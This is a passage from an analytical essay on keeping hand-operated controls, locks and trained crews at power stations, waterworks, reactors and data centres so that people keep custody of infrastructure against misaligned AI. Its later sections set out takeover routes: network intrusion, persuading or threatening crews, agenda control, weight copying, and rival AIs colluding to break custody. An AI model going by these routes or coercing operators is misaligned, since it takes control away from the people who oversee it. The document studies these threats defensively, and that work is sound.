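A company that can afford 300 people has two main choices, since 300 people can fill 60 posts around the clock:

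- It can put one person at each of the 60 most important substations and leave the other 240 empty.
- It can form 30 travelling crews of two, each responsible for ten substations.

A crew that needs 45 minutes per substation, including the drive, finishes all ten in seven and a half hours. If each crew visits its two most important substations first, the 30 crews reach the 60 vital ones within 90 minutes. The crews are the better choice for restoring power after an attack like the one in Ukraine. They also work in pairs, which is safer around high voltage. An opinion piece in T&D World, an electricity trade magazine, warns that manual processes can be more dangerous for workers.

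Permanent posts are better where a delay of 90 minutes would be too long, or where somebody has to keep watching the equipment. The company could staff those posts with a few people from the crews. Before leaving a substation, a crew must also make sure that software can't open the breaker again, for example by disconnecting its remote control with a hardwired selector and locking the selector. Otherwise the attacker can undo the work as soon as the crew leaves.

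### Designing a drill

Muncaster reports that SANS recommends testing at least once a year with the operators who would run the plant by hand. SANS also prioritizes tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an incident, and wants engineering knowledge to shape them. Companies still need drills on the real equipment, because staff can learn from talking that two people each thought the other had the key, but not that a valve has seized.

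For the waterworks, a yearly drill might go like this. The figures are again assumptions.

1. **Trigger.** An observer feeds a false tower level to the screens on a day the crew don't know in advance. The operator on duty has to notice that the float gauge disagrees and declare manual operation, without asking a manager for permission. A paper list gives the other triggers, such as commands that have no effect.
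2. **Hand-over.** The crew read the state of every pump and valve at the equipment. They set each hand control to match what the PLC was doing, then turn the selectors to "local" one at a time. If the settings don't match, the flow will jump when the selector turns.
3. **Duration.** The crew run the works for 72 hours. With 12-hour shifts, that includes five shift changes and three morning peaks in demand. It also shows how quickly the works uses up fuel, chlorine and overtime, so the owner can estimate what a month would take.
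4. **Return.** Before giving control back to the PLC, the crew compare its stored valve positions with the real ones, for the same reason as in the hand-over.

The owner should write down the pass criteria beforehand. The crew might have to reach stable control within 30 minutes, keep the tower between 40% and 90% full and the chlorine within legal limits, and record readings every hour. They have to do this without the screens, the company's telephones or files on its servers.

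CISA advises planning as if the control system were actively working against safe operation. The observer should therefore send at least one forged order during the drill, and a crew that obeys it without checking should fail the drill. A separate safety officer watches the true readings and can end the drill at any time. All automatic trips stay on, because Salem lost a turbine during a test that had disabled most of its protection.

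Seventy-two hours of manual operation is a lot to ask of a crew that has never done it. The owner could start by having them run one pump by hand for an hour on a quiet day, and add a short session every month so that the yearly drill isn't their only practice.

Several things would make a pass almost worthless:

- Managers announced the date and put extra people on the shift.
- The veterans did the difficult steps. It is better to send them home and see who can replace them.
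- The drill ended before the first shift change.
- Someone glanced at a control screen "just to check".
- The supplier's engineer happened to be on site.
- The crew reported nothing that needed fixing.

An honest pass is also weaker evidence than it seems. A crew that can cope only 80% of the time has about a 41% chance of passing four yearly drills in a row (0.8⁴). The owner should keep the measurements from each drill as well as the result, because a crew could pass every drill for four years while its time to reach stable control rose steadily from 12 minutes to 28.

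## How digital retrofits and remote operation remove these controls

Crews can only practise on hand controls that still exist. Owners usually remove these controls one at a time, when a part wears out or they get money for an upgrade, and mostly for good reasons.

Nobody publishes a count of human-only control points, so the claim that they are steadily disappearing rests on individual cases. *Securing the Modern Grid* (Culler, Stolworthy and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of utilities worldwide are prioritising grid modernisation. That is the closest available figure, but it measures intentions, and much of the spending is unrelated to manual controls.

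The smart meter is an example of how a control can disappear without anyone deciding to remove it. Utilities buy smart meters mainly to read them remotely, but many models also contain a switch that the utility can open over the network. Software can now cut off thousands of houses at once, whereas a worker used to have to visit each one.

### The case for replacing old equipment

Limerick, a two-reactor nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, illustrates why owners replace analog controls with digital ones. In January 2026 the NRC allowed its owner, Constellation, to replace several analog safety systems with a single digital one. According to NRC (2026), Limerick is the first operating US plant with permission for such a broad change, and much of the US fleet still relies on analog controls. Constellation (2026) puts the cost at $167 million and expects the new equipment to be more reliable and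 easier to monitor.

A shortage of spare parts is often the most urgent reason to replace analog controls. A relay system may work for 40 years, but the manufacturer may stop making its parts after 20, and a plant that buys old stock can't be sure it was stored well. Limerick replaced the analog controls of Unit 1's main turbine in 2014, and Williams, who worked for the owner at the time, lists obsolescence and reliability among the reasons.

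Digital equipment is also better at finding its own faults. A hidden fault in a relay usually remains until someone tests the relay, whereas a digital system can check itself continuously. With a yearly test, the single channel in the earlier calculation fails on about 1 demand in 230. If self-checks caught 90% of the channel's hidden faults at once and the yearly test found the rest, it would fail on about 1 demand in 2,300.

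Fewer manual tests mean fewer chances to make a mistake. Salem's turbine broke apart during a manual test. Remote operation also keeps operators away from large breakers, which can fail and throw out an electric arc hot enough to kill the person at the handle.

*I&C Insights from the Limerick Safety Related Systems Upgrade Project* (Schumacher, 2024) gives illustrative figures of 8 to 12 fewer full-time staff and savings of more than $4 million a year. At $4 million a year, recovering $167 million would take about 42 years, and Unit 1's licence expires in 2044. Schumacher's payback estimate of 12 to 15 years assumed a capital cost of only $70–120 million. The presentation also lists avoided costs, such as the rising price of old parts, so the financial case depends heavily on how expensive it would be to keep the old system running.

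Evidence that retrofits prevent accidents is weaker. EPRI concluded that replacing a mechanical overspeed trip could reduce the risk of damage, but comparisons of accident rates before and after retrofits are hard to find.

The benefit of self-checking also disappears if the owner stops testing by hand. In the example, the 10% of faults that the self-checks miss could then stay hidden for the life of the equipment. Over 20 years, the channel would fail on about 1 demand in 114 on average, twice as often as with yearly tests and no self-checks.

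### What changes at Limerick

NRC's *Limerick Generating Station, Units 1 and 2* (2026) describes both the old and new systems. The old one uses de-energise-to-trip relays, so it is fail-safe if the power fails. The new one starts emergency cooling like this:

1. Computers in four channels compare sensor readings with stored limits.
2. Other computers count the votes and usually act if two of the four channels agree.
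3. They send a command to an interface module, a set of circuit boards that controls one valve or pump.
4. If the main computers fail, a separate digital backup can send its command to the same module.

The NRC considered what would happen if one software fault disabled all the main computers. It found that the backup and the operators would together keep the plant safe. The buttons that shut down the reactor are hardwired, so they would still work.

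The interface modules were a harder problem. Their logic is built into a configurable chip rather than run as ordinary software, but they all share the same design. If they all failed together, no automatic or manual command from the control room would reach many of the valves and pumps that cool the reactor. Constellation argued that extensive testing gave reasonable assurance that the modules had no hidden design fault.

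The NRC found that Constellation hadn't shown that anyone had tested the finished chip with unexpected inputs, and that the simulations had left some inputs out. It still concluded that the tests made a shared failure much less likely. It approved the design partly because alarms would reveal failed modules and operators could respond in other ways, including actions outside the control room.

This analysis is about design mistakes. Limerick has a separate cybersecurity plan, and nothing in the evaluation suggests that an outsider could reach the new system. But if the crew stopped trusting the new system, they would have a human-only way to stop the reactor but no equivalent in the control room for much of the cooling equipment.

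The approval also moves the requirement to keep the shutdown buttons working out of the technical specifications, a part of the licence that Constellation can't change without the NRC's approval, and into documents that Constellation controls. The requirements for 13 other manual functions move too. The NRC reasoned that the plant's standard accident analysis doesn't rely on these functions and that they have little effect on risk. Constellation will test them under its own quality assurance programme.

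That reasoning is uncomfortable, because the analysis of a software failure does rely on operators shutting down the reactor by hand. An operator also had to shut down a reactor by hand at Salem in 1983. Constellation would struggle to justify removing the buttons, but it now has more freedom to decide how often to test them.

The amendments also allow automated aids that carry out some safety-system operations for the operators. These aids should reduce mistakes in an emergency, but they give operators less practice at doing the work themselves.

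Progress has been slow. Constellation applied in September 2022 and waited more than three years for approval. Idaho National Laboratory's *Safety Related Instrumentation Control Pilot Upgrade* (2024) described an industry reluctant to digitise reactor protection because of the regulatory and financial risks of going first. Constellation has now taken much of that risk at Limerick, and the NRC expects its approval to make later upgrades easier. Constellation (2026) reported in June that it had completed upgrades during a refuelling outage at Unit 1, but it is unclear whether they included the new protection system.

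### Reactors without operators on site

The NRC's plans for microreactors go further. In June 2026, the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Top US Nuclear Regulator Is Rewriting Its Rules* described these as reactors that generate 20 megawatts or less and reported that no commercial ones were operating anywhere.

The NRC published a proposed rule for these reactors, called Part 57, on 1 May, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). Under the NRC's *Proposed Part 57*, companies could design reactors for off-site or autonomous operation, with fewer duties for operators. Targeted inspections would replace full-time inspectors at each site. One licensed operator might oversee a whole fleet, according to Power Magazine.

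Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* (2026) notes that the NRC asked for comments on remote and autonomous operation, among other topics. The microreactor rule was probably still a proposal in late October. Reuters' *US nuclear power regulator allows applicants to include data from agency projects* (2026) reported on 22 October that the NRC had finalised a different rule and called it the first major change since President Trump ordered faster reviews in May 2025.

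A broader rule for advanced reactors, Part 53, took effect on 29 April, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute (2026), an industry group. It allows operators to work under a general licence, so the NRC doesn't have to license each one. PolicyRisk's *NRC Speeds Up Approval for Sci-Fi Nuclear Reactors* says the rule also allows smaller crews and remote operation.

The argument for running small reactors without an operator on site is good as far as radiation is concerned. A small reactor contains much less fuel than a large one, and some designs can shed their remaining heat without pumps after they shut down. If a reactor can't hurt anyone when left alone, an operator beside it adds little safety and may make mistakes.

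Cost is a weaker argument for operating the largest microreactors remotely than for the smallest. On the earlier assumptions, one post staffed around the clock costs $600,000 a year. A 20-megawatt reactor running at full output all year produces 175,200 megawatt-hours, so the post adds about $3.40 per megawatt-hour. For a 1-megawatt reactor, the same post adds about $68 per megawatt-hour, which could make the project unaffordable.

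Remote operation also concentrates control. If one centre runs ten reactors, whoever takes over the centre may control all ten, with nobody on site to notice or object. The owner could give each site a hardwired shutdown switch and a lockable output breaker, and train someone who lives nearby to use them. That person could then stop the reactor but not run it.

An autonomous reactor that needs no outside link could keep supplying a town after someone unplugged its network cable. The town would still depend on the reactor's own software, but an attacker could no longer send the reactor commands.

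### Digital substations

In a traditional substation, copper wires carry the trip signal from a protective relay to a breaker. In a fully digital one, the relay sends a message over optical fibre to a device near the breaker, which operates the breaker's trip coil.

Replacing copper wiring with fibre has advantages. A broken copper wire may go unnoticed until the next test, but a broken fibre interrupts a stream of messages and raises an alarm at once. Workers also spend less time near measuring circuits that can develop lethal voltages if someone disconnects them wrongly.

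A hardwired "local/remote" selector works by disconnecting the wire from the relay, and that wire may no longer exist. Unless the designers put the selector between the last digital device and the coil, it becomes a software input. Large breakers usually still have a mechanical trip button on the mechanism, and many have a crank for winding the closing spring by hand. Owners should insist on both when they buy new breakers.

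Most substations had no permanent staff long before they went digital. Digital equipment therefore mainly removes what a visiting crew would use, such as the manual controls that let Ukrainian crews restore power in 2015. Culler and colleagues describe US federal grants that help utilities install digital controls and sensors. Such grants could require utilities to keep working manual controls, at little extra cost.

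### Data centres with few people

Data centres had fewer of these controls to lose, since owners can often build them without an emergency power-off button. The biggest change has been in who is on site. Staff can switch servers on and off through networked power strips, and a small management computer inside each server lets them reinstall its software from another continent. These devices leave the breakers in place but give owners fewer reasons to keep anyone near them.

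In 2018 Google gave an AI system direct control of the cooling in several of its data centres. Every five minutes the AI used thousands of sensor readings to choose new settings, and a conventional control system checked them against safety limits before applying them. Operators could return to ordinary automation at any time. Google reported average energy savings of about 30%.

Some evidence suggests that servers are more reliable without people around. From 2018 to 2020, Microsoft ran 855 servers in a sealed cylinder on the seabed off Orkney. The servers failed about an eighth as often as comparable ones on land. Microsoft thought the dry nitrogen inside and the absence of people bumping into things had probably helped. It has since ended the project, but companies are testing robots that could replace parts in ordinary data centers.

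An outage of about six hours at Facebook on 4 October 2021 showed the drawback of remote operation. A mistake during maintenance disconnected the company's data centres from one another and from the internet, and engineers lost the remote tools they would normally have used to fix it. The company had to send people to the sites, where strict physical security slowed them down.

Hands-on access did solve the problem, and nobody was attacking the company. At a site with no staff, the time to operate a breaker includes driving there, getting through the locked gate and finding someone who knows which breaker it is. In the earlier illustration, six teams already on site needed about 20 minutes to turn off the computers. If the nearest team were two hours away, the six teams would need at least two hours and 20 minutes, far longer than the 13 minutes the model took to copy its weights.

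### Nuclear command systems and uncrewed weapons

The US has started replacing old hardware in its nuclear command system. In 2016 congressional auditors reported that a system for sending orders to nuclear forces still used eight-inch floppy disks. The Air Force replaced them with solid-state storage in 2019. This didn't affect the launch keys, but it removed a small part of the "protection through antiquity" that an officer described to Wiese.

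Keeping old equipment also has risks. In October 2010 a hardware fault at a base in Wyoming cut a launch crew's normal contact with 50 Minuteman missiles for most of an hour. The Air Force is developing a replacement missile, Sentinel, with new launch centres and a new command system, but auditors said in 2025 that delays might keep some Minuteman missiles in service until 2050.

The details of Sentinel's launch circuits are secret, so outsiders can't apply the three tests to them. The designers could keep the two crew members and their separate switches while changing everything behind the switches.

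Uncrewed weapons are changing faster. The US Replicator programme, announced in August 2023, aimed to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years. It reportedly delivered hundreds by the deadline, but that is still a lot of equipment with no crew aboard.

Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases in June 2025 showed that the last chance to stop a weapon by hand can come well before its launch. Trucks carried drones deep into Russia in wooden cabins. The roofs opened by remote command, and the drones flew out to attack parked bombers. The last people who could have physically kept the drones from launching were those who loaded and delivered them. If weapons wait in containers for weeks, a safety pin that someone pulls before delivery can't prevent the launch. A lockable switch on each container could, but only if a person were close enough to reach it in time, and keeping someone that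 close would defeat the purpose of many such weapons.

### AI inside the control system

Most retrofits install conventional software, which engineers can test against a fixed specification. Owners are now adding AI too. In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries published CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which gives voluntary advice on this.

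The agencies are firmest about safety functions, writing that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology because they can invent false information and may not be reliable enough. They are more open to other kinds of machine learning, such as a model that predicts when a generator will need repairs.

On oversight, they advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, warning that with direct AI control a problem can grow before operators notice. Where AI changes the control logic, owners should add points where a person can step in. Staff should also learn to check the AI's output with other instruments or their own senses. This addresses the third test, whether the person depends on software for readings.

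The agencies want every process that uses AI to be able to fall back to "traditional automation or manual". Because of the "or", an owner can follow the advice by switching from an AI model to an ordinary PLC, which an attacker may also control. The person in the loop may likewise be someone clicking "approve" on a screen. The advice doesn't require either one to be a control point that only a human can operate.

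The agencies write that, as owners gain experience, software safety thresholds can shift from fixed limits to detecting unusual patterns. This may catch subtle faults earlier, but it could also weaken existing protection, because a spring or thermostat can enforce only a fixed limit. Owners should add pattern detection but keep the fixed limits.

According to CISA and its partners, some modern PLCs already run small trained models to detect anomalies, balance loads or keep equipment in a safe state, while language models are mostly used in business systems. Some suppliers build AI into their devices, which may then need an internet connection to work. The agencies tell buyers to ask for details of these features and the ability to turn them off.

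This evidence doesn't show how many plants let AI act without a person's approval, though Google has done so with its cooling system. The safest design is probably Google's plus a hardwired limit that neither the AI nor the conventional control system can change.

### Reviewing a proposed change

An owner can catch most accidental removals with a short review before ordering new equipment. Someone who knows the wiring should answer four questions:

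1. **Which of the three tests changes?** Software may gain the ability to operate the equipment, stop a person from operating it, or supply the readings that person acts on.
2. **What replaces the lost control?** An on-screen button doesn't replace a handwheel.
3. **Who can restore it, and how fast?** If only the supplier can, the owner needs to know how long the supplier would take when every customer is calling.
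4. **Does the old device stay connected and maintained?** If it stays in place but nobody tests it, people may rely on a control that no longer works.

Demolishing the old system often means a plant can't go back to it if operators are dissatisfied with the new one. Limerick's plans for its old backup shutdown system, for example, included a 30-day demolition period in which the automatic functions would be out of service and other measures would take their place, according to the Federal Register (2024).

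The review should also check what "independent" means. According to correspondence with the NRC, Constellation found that a high-water-level trip at Limerick was independent of the new protection system but used a PLC. That independence protects against a fault in the new system but not necessarily against an attacker.

### An illustration: replacing a relay trip system

Suppose a steam power station has a 40-year-old relay system with two channels, either of which can shut off the steam. The owner is considering replacing it with a fully digital system, the same digital system with an independent hardwired trip, or new relays in the old design. All the figures in this example are assumptions.

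| Question | Fully digital | Digital with a hardwired trip | New relays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which test changes? | Software can now cause a trip or block one | Software can cause a trip but can't block the hardwired one | None |
| What replaces the lost control? | A button on a screen | A relay trip and a button, with their own steam valve | Nothing is lost |
| Who can restore it, and how fast? | The supplier, in two weeks | Plant electricians can repair the hardwired trip in a day, but the digital part takes two weeks | Plant electricians, in a day |
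| Does the old device stay? | No | A small part does, with a yearly test | The design does, with new parts |

Each relay or digital channel develops dangerous faults at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, and 5% of faults affect both channels of a pair. The digital channels detect 90% of their faults immediately. Staff test everything once a year. Using the earlier formulas, the chance that the turbine doesn't trip when it should is:

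| Option | Ordinary fault | Attacker controls the digital channels |
|---|---|---|
| Fully digital | 1 in 45,000 | Nearly certain |
| Digital with a hardwired trip | Less than 1 in 1 million | 1 in 230 |
| New relays | 1 in 4,100 | 1 in 4,100 |

The fully digital system is about eleven times as reliable as the relays if nobody attacks it. Suppose the turbine needs to trip once every five years. The relays would then cause about one more failure every 22,000 years than the digital system. The relays are still safer overall if the chance of a successful attack that also endangers the turbine is greater than 1 in 22,000 per year. Nobody can measure such a small probability, and after the attacks of late 2026 few owners could be confident that their own risk is below that level.

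Adding a hardwired trip is the best choice for most plants because it keeps the digital system's fault detection and still gives good protection if the computers are compromised. At an attack probability of 1 in 1,000 per year, the expected failure rate is about one in 230,000 years, compared with one in 20,000 for the relays and one in 1,000 for the fully digital system. There is a precedent in nuclear power: EDF Energy records that a non-computerised safety system was added to the British version of its EPR reactor design.

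These figures leave out the relays' ability to keep a station running after an attack on its digital system. The relays still protect the turbine, so the crew can keep running it if they can also regulate the steam by hand. With digital protection, the hardwired trip can still shut the turbine down safely, but the owner shouldn't restart on that trip alone, and the station may be down for two weeks while the supplier rebuilds the rest of the system. A station that is a town's only source of power should therefore seriously consider new relays, provided it can buy enough spares.

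Reviewing changes one at a time can miss a gradual loss of manual control. Suppose a waterworks has five pumps that people can start by hand, and each year it replaces one with a model that only software can start. For the first four years, a reviewer can truthfully write that at least one pump still has hand controls. But if the town needs three pumps to meet demand, the works can no longer supply it by hand after the third replacement. The owner should decide beforehand how many hand-operated pumps the town needs and check each proposal against that number.

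## Whether such controls would prolong human custody

Maintaining hand-operated pumps costs a waterworks money every year. Concern about misaligned AI justifies that expense only if the pumps would keep people in charge longer. Nobody has tested whether they would, so the case for them rests on arguments from security engineering, forecasts about AI and robots, and a few role-playing exercises.

### Limits that intelligence can't remove

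Vermeer and Heitzenrater reject the common assumption that no barrier would hold a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, for long. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, which summarises their 2025 RAND report, they write that some limits on computing, information and the manipulation of physical objects apply to any intelligence, and that engineers can build safeguards on these limits.

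In their example, Alice sends Bob a message that an AI called AIvan wants to read. As AIvan becomes more capable, Alice and Bob move their stored keys offline, shield their equipment against radio signals and switch to encryption that should withstand quantum computers. Their last resort is a one-time pad, a random key as long as the message that they use only once. Without the key, every message of that length is equally likely, so AIvan can't work out the message however clever it is. It has to get the key from a person or from wherever it is stored.

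A padlocked breaker likewise forces an AI to work through a person. Vermeer and Heitzenrater think persuasion is unreliable and that people are likely to detect it, especially if several of them have to agree. The earlier arithmetic on key holders supports this if one forged order can't deceive them all.

The argument is offered as a hypothesis. It doesn't depend on any defence being perfect, only on defences making an attacker use more time, computing or energy and giving people a better chance of noticing. A power station is also harder to protect than an encrypted message, because people can lock a key in a safe and leave it there, while a station needs fuel, spare parts and contractors every week.

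Gruetzemacher builds on their work. Some losses of control would be "extremely costly" to reverse and others "impossible". The aim is to use physical controls to move cases from the second group to the first. One proposal is that all large energy systems keep a rapid shutdown that people operate physically and that nobody can bypass "through cyber means alone". Restarting would take two people, each proving their identity in person. Another proposal is that hardware should make autonomous robots stop working unless people regularly renew their authorisation.

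The word "alone" matters because a shutdown that passes this test could still fail if someone deceives the operator. Such a shutdown also gives people only a veto. Gruetzemacher treats cutting off power as a last resort that could disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people, and admits that leaders might not dare to use it. Preparing food supplies and backup power beforehand would make the threat believable. The small gas engines in the earlier illustration provide that backup power for one town.

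Gruetzemacher also expects such preparations to deter an AI system from attempting a takeover, because they would make its plans less certain. This seems right for a cautious system with time to spare, but a system that expects people to replace it soon may take large risks anyway, as the same paper points out.

### Objections from past failures, speed and scale

Air gaps and encryption have already failed against human attackers. Stuxnet, for example, crossed an air gap. It therefore seems odd to rely on these defenses against something cleverer. In the early 2000s, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky played an AI locked in a box and, using only text, often talked volunteers into letting it out.

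But he didn't always succeed, and no volunteer had a colleague to consult. Someone probably carried Stuxnet into Natanz, and the Triton attackers benefited from a key switch that staff had left in the wrong position. These failures are a good reason to spend more on the people and procedures around a lock, but not to leave the lock off, since the attackers would have had less to do without it.

A stronger objection is that these controls could take too long to put in place. Limerick waited more than three years for permission to change its safety systems, and AI could improve enormously in that time. Owners can fit padlocks and mechanical keys within weeks, but training a crew to run a station by hand takes much longer.

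There are also too many things to guard individually, since cars, chemical plants, water systems and weapons can all hurt people. A superintelligence might even invent weapons that no existing lock would stop. Custody requires less, because people only have to hold some of the things the AI needs, rather than protect everything it could use against them.

Manual controls don't stop an AI from threatening people if it can hurt them in other ways. Suppose it can't open a station's breakers but has found a way to poison a city's water. It could order the crew to keep its data centre running, and the crew might reasonably obey, or their government might tell them to.

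There are two partial replies. A threat reveals the AI, so people elsewhere can start responding, whereas a silent intrusion might go unnoticed for months. An AI that needs the crew also loses something by harming them, though this reply gets weaker as the AI learns to manage without them.

A manual control point also stops being human-only if a robot can walk into the switchroom and lift the handle. For now, an owner can keep robots out, but that becomes harder to justify once robots do the maintenance.

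### When AI could manage without people

Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, proposes self-sufficiency as a milestone for AI in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026). She defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. It would have to repair power stations, mine quartz, make chips and construct new buildings to house them. In January 2026 she thought this might be possible within five years and was more likely than not within ten.

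The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks it will take much longer for AI to stop needing humans. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, his debate with Cotra, he puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years and gives a median of 50 years, with a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

Cotra and Lee disagree mostly about robots. Cotra thinks today's humanoid robots are limited more by their intelligence than by their hardware. Lee thinks their hands aren't good enough, and that a robot isn't worth having if a motor in its elbow wears out every week. Six years ago, Lee visited a company whose delivery robots seemed ready to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere.

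Lee also points to knowledge that nobody has written down. He thinks restarting the chip factories might take decades if everyone in the industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that more capable systems could work out the rest by trial and error.

Cotra's side has gained some support since January. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reports Anthropic data showing that the company's models have accelerated coding, debugging and research. That makes better robot software more likely, but it doesn't solve mechanical problems such as the elbow.

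Human custody could lose much of its value well before AI is fully self-sufficient. Cotra guesses that keeping today's AI running takes tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees. Cotra says that if that number fell to a few thousand, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could become very important. Lee can also imagine people wearing cameras and earpieces and doing exactly what an AI tells them, a decade or more before robots can do everything. He hopes people would refuse. If enough of them didn't, a crew with rare skills would be easier to replace, because the AI could coach someone else through the same job.

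Planned Obsolescence, Cotra's newsletter, describes how the change might speed up. She divides the automation of any industry into three thresholds:

- **Adequacy:** machines could produce something, however slowly, with no people at all.
- **Parity:** removing the AI would slow the industry more than removing the people.
- **Supremacy:** the industry would produce more without people, as in chess, where a human partner only gets in the computer's way.

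Cotra expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years and parity perhaps a couple of years later. With millions of AI researchers then at work, supremacy might take only one more year. The systems they built would learn physical work much faster, and chip and power production would follow. If she is right, the chance of replacing a station's crew could stay close to zero for years and then rise steeply.

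Workers might also lose the ability to block new plants by withholding their savings. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models the point at which automation can finance itself without savings from wages. To reach it, each advance in automation must generate enough extra savings from other income to cover the extra investment it needs. Human owners could still collect that income, so this wouldn't by itself put AI in charge.

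On a smaller scale, *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) examines the prospect of AI agents that earn enough to pay for their own operation, and the remaining technical barriers. Such an agent wouldn't need to break into anything, because it could rent computing from an ordinary data centre, which would buy its electricity from an ordinary power station.

### Giving custody away

Selling electricity to an agent like that doesn't end human custody, because the crew can still cut off the supply. But the owner may later remove the crew or the hand controls to save money. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes where this could lead in a scenario called the "production web". Companies automate their purchasing, then their production schedules and deliveries, until almost all their operations run without meaningful human oversight. Any company that slows down alone loses business to the others. When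 a government tries to regulate them, the companies threaten to move, and other countries offer them tax incentives.

Power stations are less exposed to this than most businesses, because a station that supplies a town can't move abroad. A regulator could make a minimum number of hand controls a condition of the station's licence. Companies have more choice about where to build data centres, so one country's rules would do less to keep those under human control.

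The controls can also remain in place while the people using them stop making real decisions. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux, who has modelled this with the mathematician Alvin Moon, describes three ways it can happen. An organisation can automate people out of a decision, or it can let AIs join the group that decides. The third way, "agenda control", is harder to see: people still choose, but from options an AI has selected.

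A crew under agenda control would still turn the keys, but only for requests that software had prepared. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how many kinds of task the AI handles. A station could easily record how often its crew refuses requests. Two years without a refusal would mean either that the software is excellent or that the crew has stopped checking.

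He also explains why people might not be able to reverse the change. The AIs would have to agree to give up control, people might no longer have the skills to take over, and removing AI from so many decisions would be complicated and expensive. Regular drills help preserve the skills, but the other two problems are much easier to avoid by refusing the first change than to fix after many changes have been made.

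### A simple model of how long custody lasts

The arguments so far suggest four ways in which people could lose custody of a power station. This model gives each a constant yearly rate. The rates are assumptions for illustration:

- An AI takes control through the network (cyber): 0.5
- It persuades, bribes or threatens the crew (persuasion): 0.2
- The owner removes the hand controls or the crew (voluntary removal): 0.2
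- The AI replaces the station or its crew with something it controls (substitution): 0.1

If the routes are independent, the rates add up, and the expected time until people lose custody is

1 / (0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 1 year

Closing the cyber route completely leaves

1 / (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 2 years

These are averages, and the actual time varies a lot. The chance that custody lasts at least t years is e^(−Λt), where Λ is the total rate. With all four routes open, custody has a 37% chance of lasting a year and less than a 1% chance of lasting five. With the cyber route closed, the chances are 61% and 8%.

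| What people do | Total yearly rate | Expected custody |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0 | 1 year |
| End voluntary removal only | 0.8 | 1.25 years |
| Close the cyber route only | 0.5 | 2 years |
| Close the cyber route and end voluntary removal | 0.3 | 3.3 years |
| Do both and halve persuasion | 0.2 | 5 years |
| Close every route except substitution | 0.1 | 10 years |

Ending voluntary removal of the controls prolongs human custody by three months if the network is open and by 16 months if it is closed. Each measure makes the other more valuable, so an owner who pays for hardwired controls should also promise not to remove them.

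The doubling depends on cyber attacks making up half of the total rate. Closing a route that accounts for a share f of that rate multiplies the expected length of custody by 1/(1 − f). If cyber attacks made up 90% of the total, closing that route would extend custody tenfold, but if they made up 10%, it would add only about 11%. Nobody knows the real share. It is probably high today at sites with remote access, since public reports from late 2026 describe many AI-enabled intrusions, and no AI is known to have talked a station's crew into handing over control.

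Several of the model's assumptions make hand controls look better than they are. An adversary that can't get in through the network will put more effort into persuading the crew. If this doubled the persuasion rate to 0.4, closing the cyber route would give 1.4 years of custody, not two. Vermeer and Heitzenrater are in effect assuming that most of the effort shifted to persuasion would fail.

The model also assumes that the cyber route is closed on the first day. If the work took two years, there would be a 14% chance that people still had custody when it was finished, and the expected length of custody would rise from 1 year to 1.14. A cheap measure that halved the cyber rate after three months would raise it to 1.26 years. This favours starting with padlocks, unplugged cables and mechanical keys while the bigger projects are under way.

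The rate of substitution is unlikely to be constant, because a new power station takes years to build, robots can't yet run one, and Cotra expects progress to accelerate. Substitution also differs from the other routes because the crew may still hold the old station after the AI has stopped needing it, though people would lose the bargaining power that the station gave them.

A better version assumes that substitution can't happen before a certain date and is complete on that date. If the other routes have a combined rate c and the date is D years away, the expected time is

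(1 − e^(−cD)) / c

With the cyber route closed, c is 0.4. Cotra's forecast, 10 years away, then gives 2.45 years of useful custody, and Lee's, 50 years away, gives 2.5. The difference between the forecasts hardly matters here, because people would probably lose custody in some other way first. If much better safeguards cut c to 0.05, the same forecasts would give 7.9 and 18.4 years. The forecasts therefore matter most to people who have already dealt with persuasion and voluntary removal.

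The analysis so far covers a single station. Suppose there are 20, each with a loss rate of 0.5 a year after its owner closes the cyber route, and the AI can use any of them. People would lose the first station after about five weeks on average. If the AI needed all 20, it would take about seven years on average to gain control of the last one. These figures assume that each station is lost independently of the others and that nobody recovers one.

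If the aim is to retain bargaining power, hand controls are therefore most useful on things that are scarce and hard to replace. A chip factory with few equals is a better place for them than one of a thousand similar generators. A town that depends on one of those generators still has good reason to protect it.

### Two rival AI systems and one power station

The calculation assumes a single adversarial AI. If there are two AIs with conflicting goals, one may have reason to help the crew. No one has directly tested this, so the reasoning below uses assumed numbers.

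Suppose systems A and B both need the same station, and its yearly output is worth 100 to either of them. People hold custody, keep output worth 30 and supply each system with output worth 35. A and B could instead break custody and fight over the station, but the fight would destroy 40 of the value and leave 60 for the winner.

If they are equally strong, each can expect 0.5 × 60 = 30 from a fight. That is less than the 35 each gets now, so both do better by leaving people in charge.

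If A would win 80% of the time, it can expect 48, so it has a reason to break custody. B can expect only 12, so it has a strong reason to help people guard the station.

If the rivals are equally strong but a fight would destroy only 10, each can expect 45, and both gain from breaking custody.

More generally, let h be the value people keep and c the value a fight would destroy. A and B together get 100 − h under human custody and 100 − c from a fight, so both can gain from fighting only if h is greater than c. If people keep less than c, at least one system will always do better under human custody than by fighting.

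People may even be able to satisfy both systems. If A would win a fight 80% of the time, people could supply 49 to A and 15 to B, at least as much as each could expect from fighting, and still keep 36.

This depends on the rivals being unable to make a deal. If they could divide the station peacefully, they would lose nothing by breaking human custody, and they could share whatever people had kept. Two copies of one model might have the same goals, or might be able to check each other's intentions in ways people can't. They could also arrange for each to hold something the other needs, so that neither would have to trust a promise. But an AI that is deceiving people has given its rival a good reason to doubt its word.

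People can also push A and B to cooperate against them by announcing that they will soon replace both, since neither system then has much to lose by cooperating.

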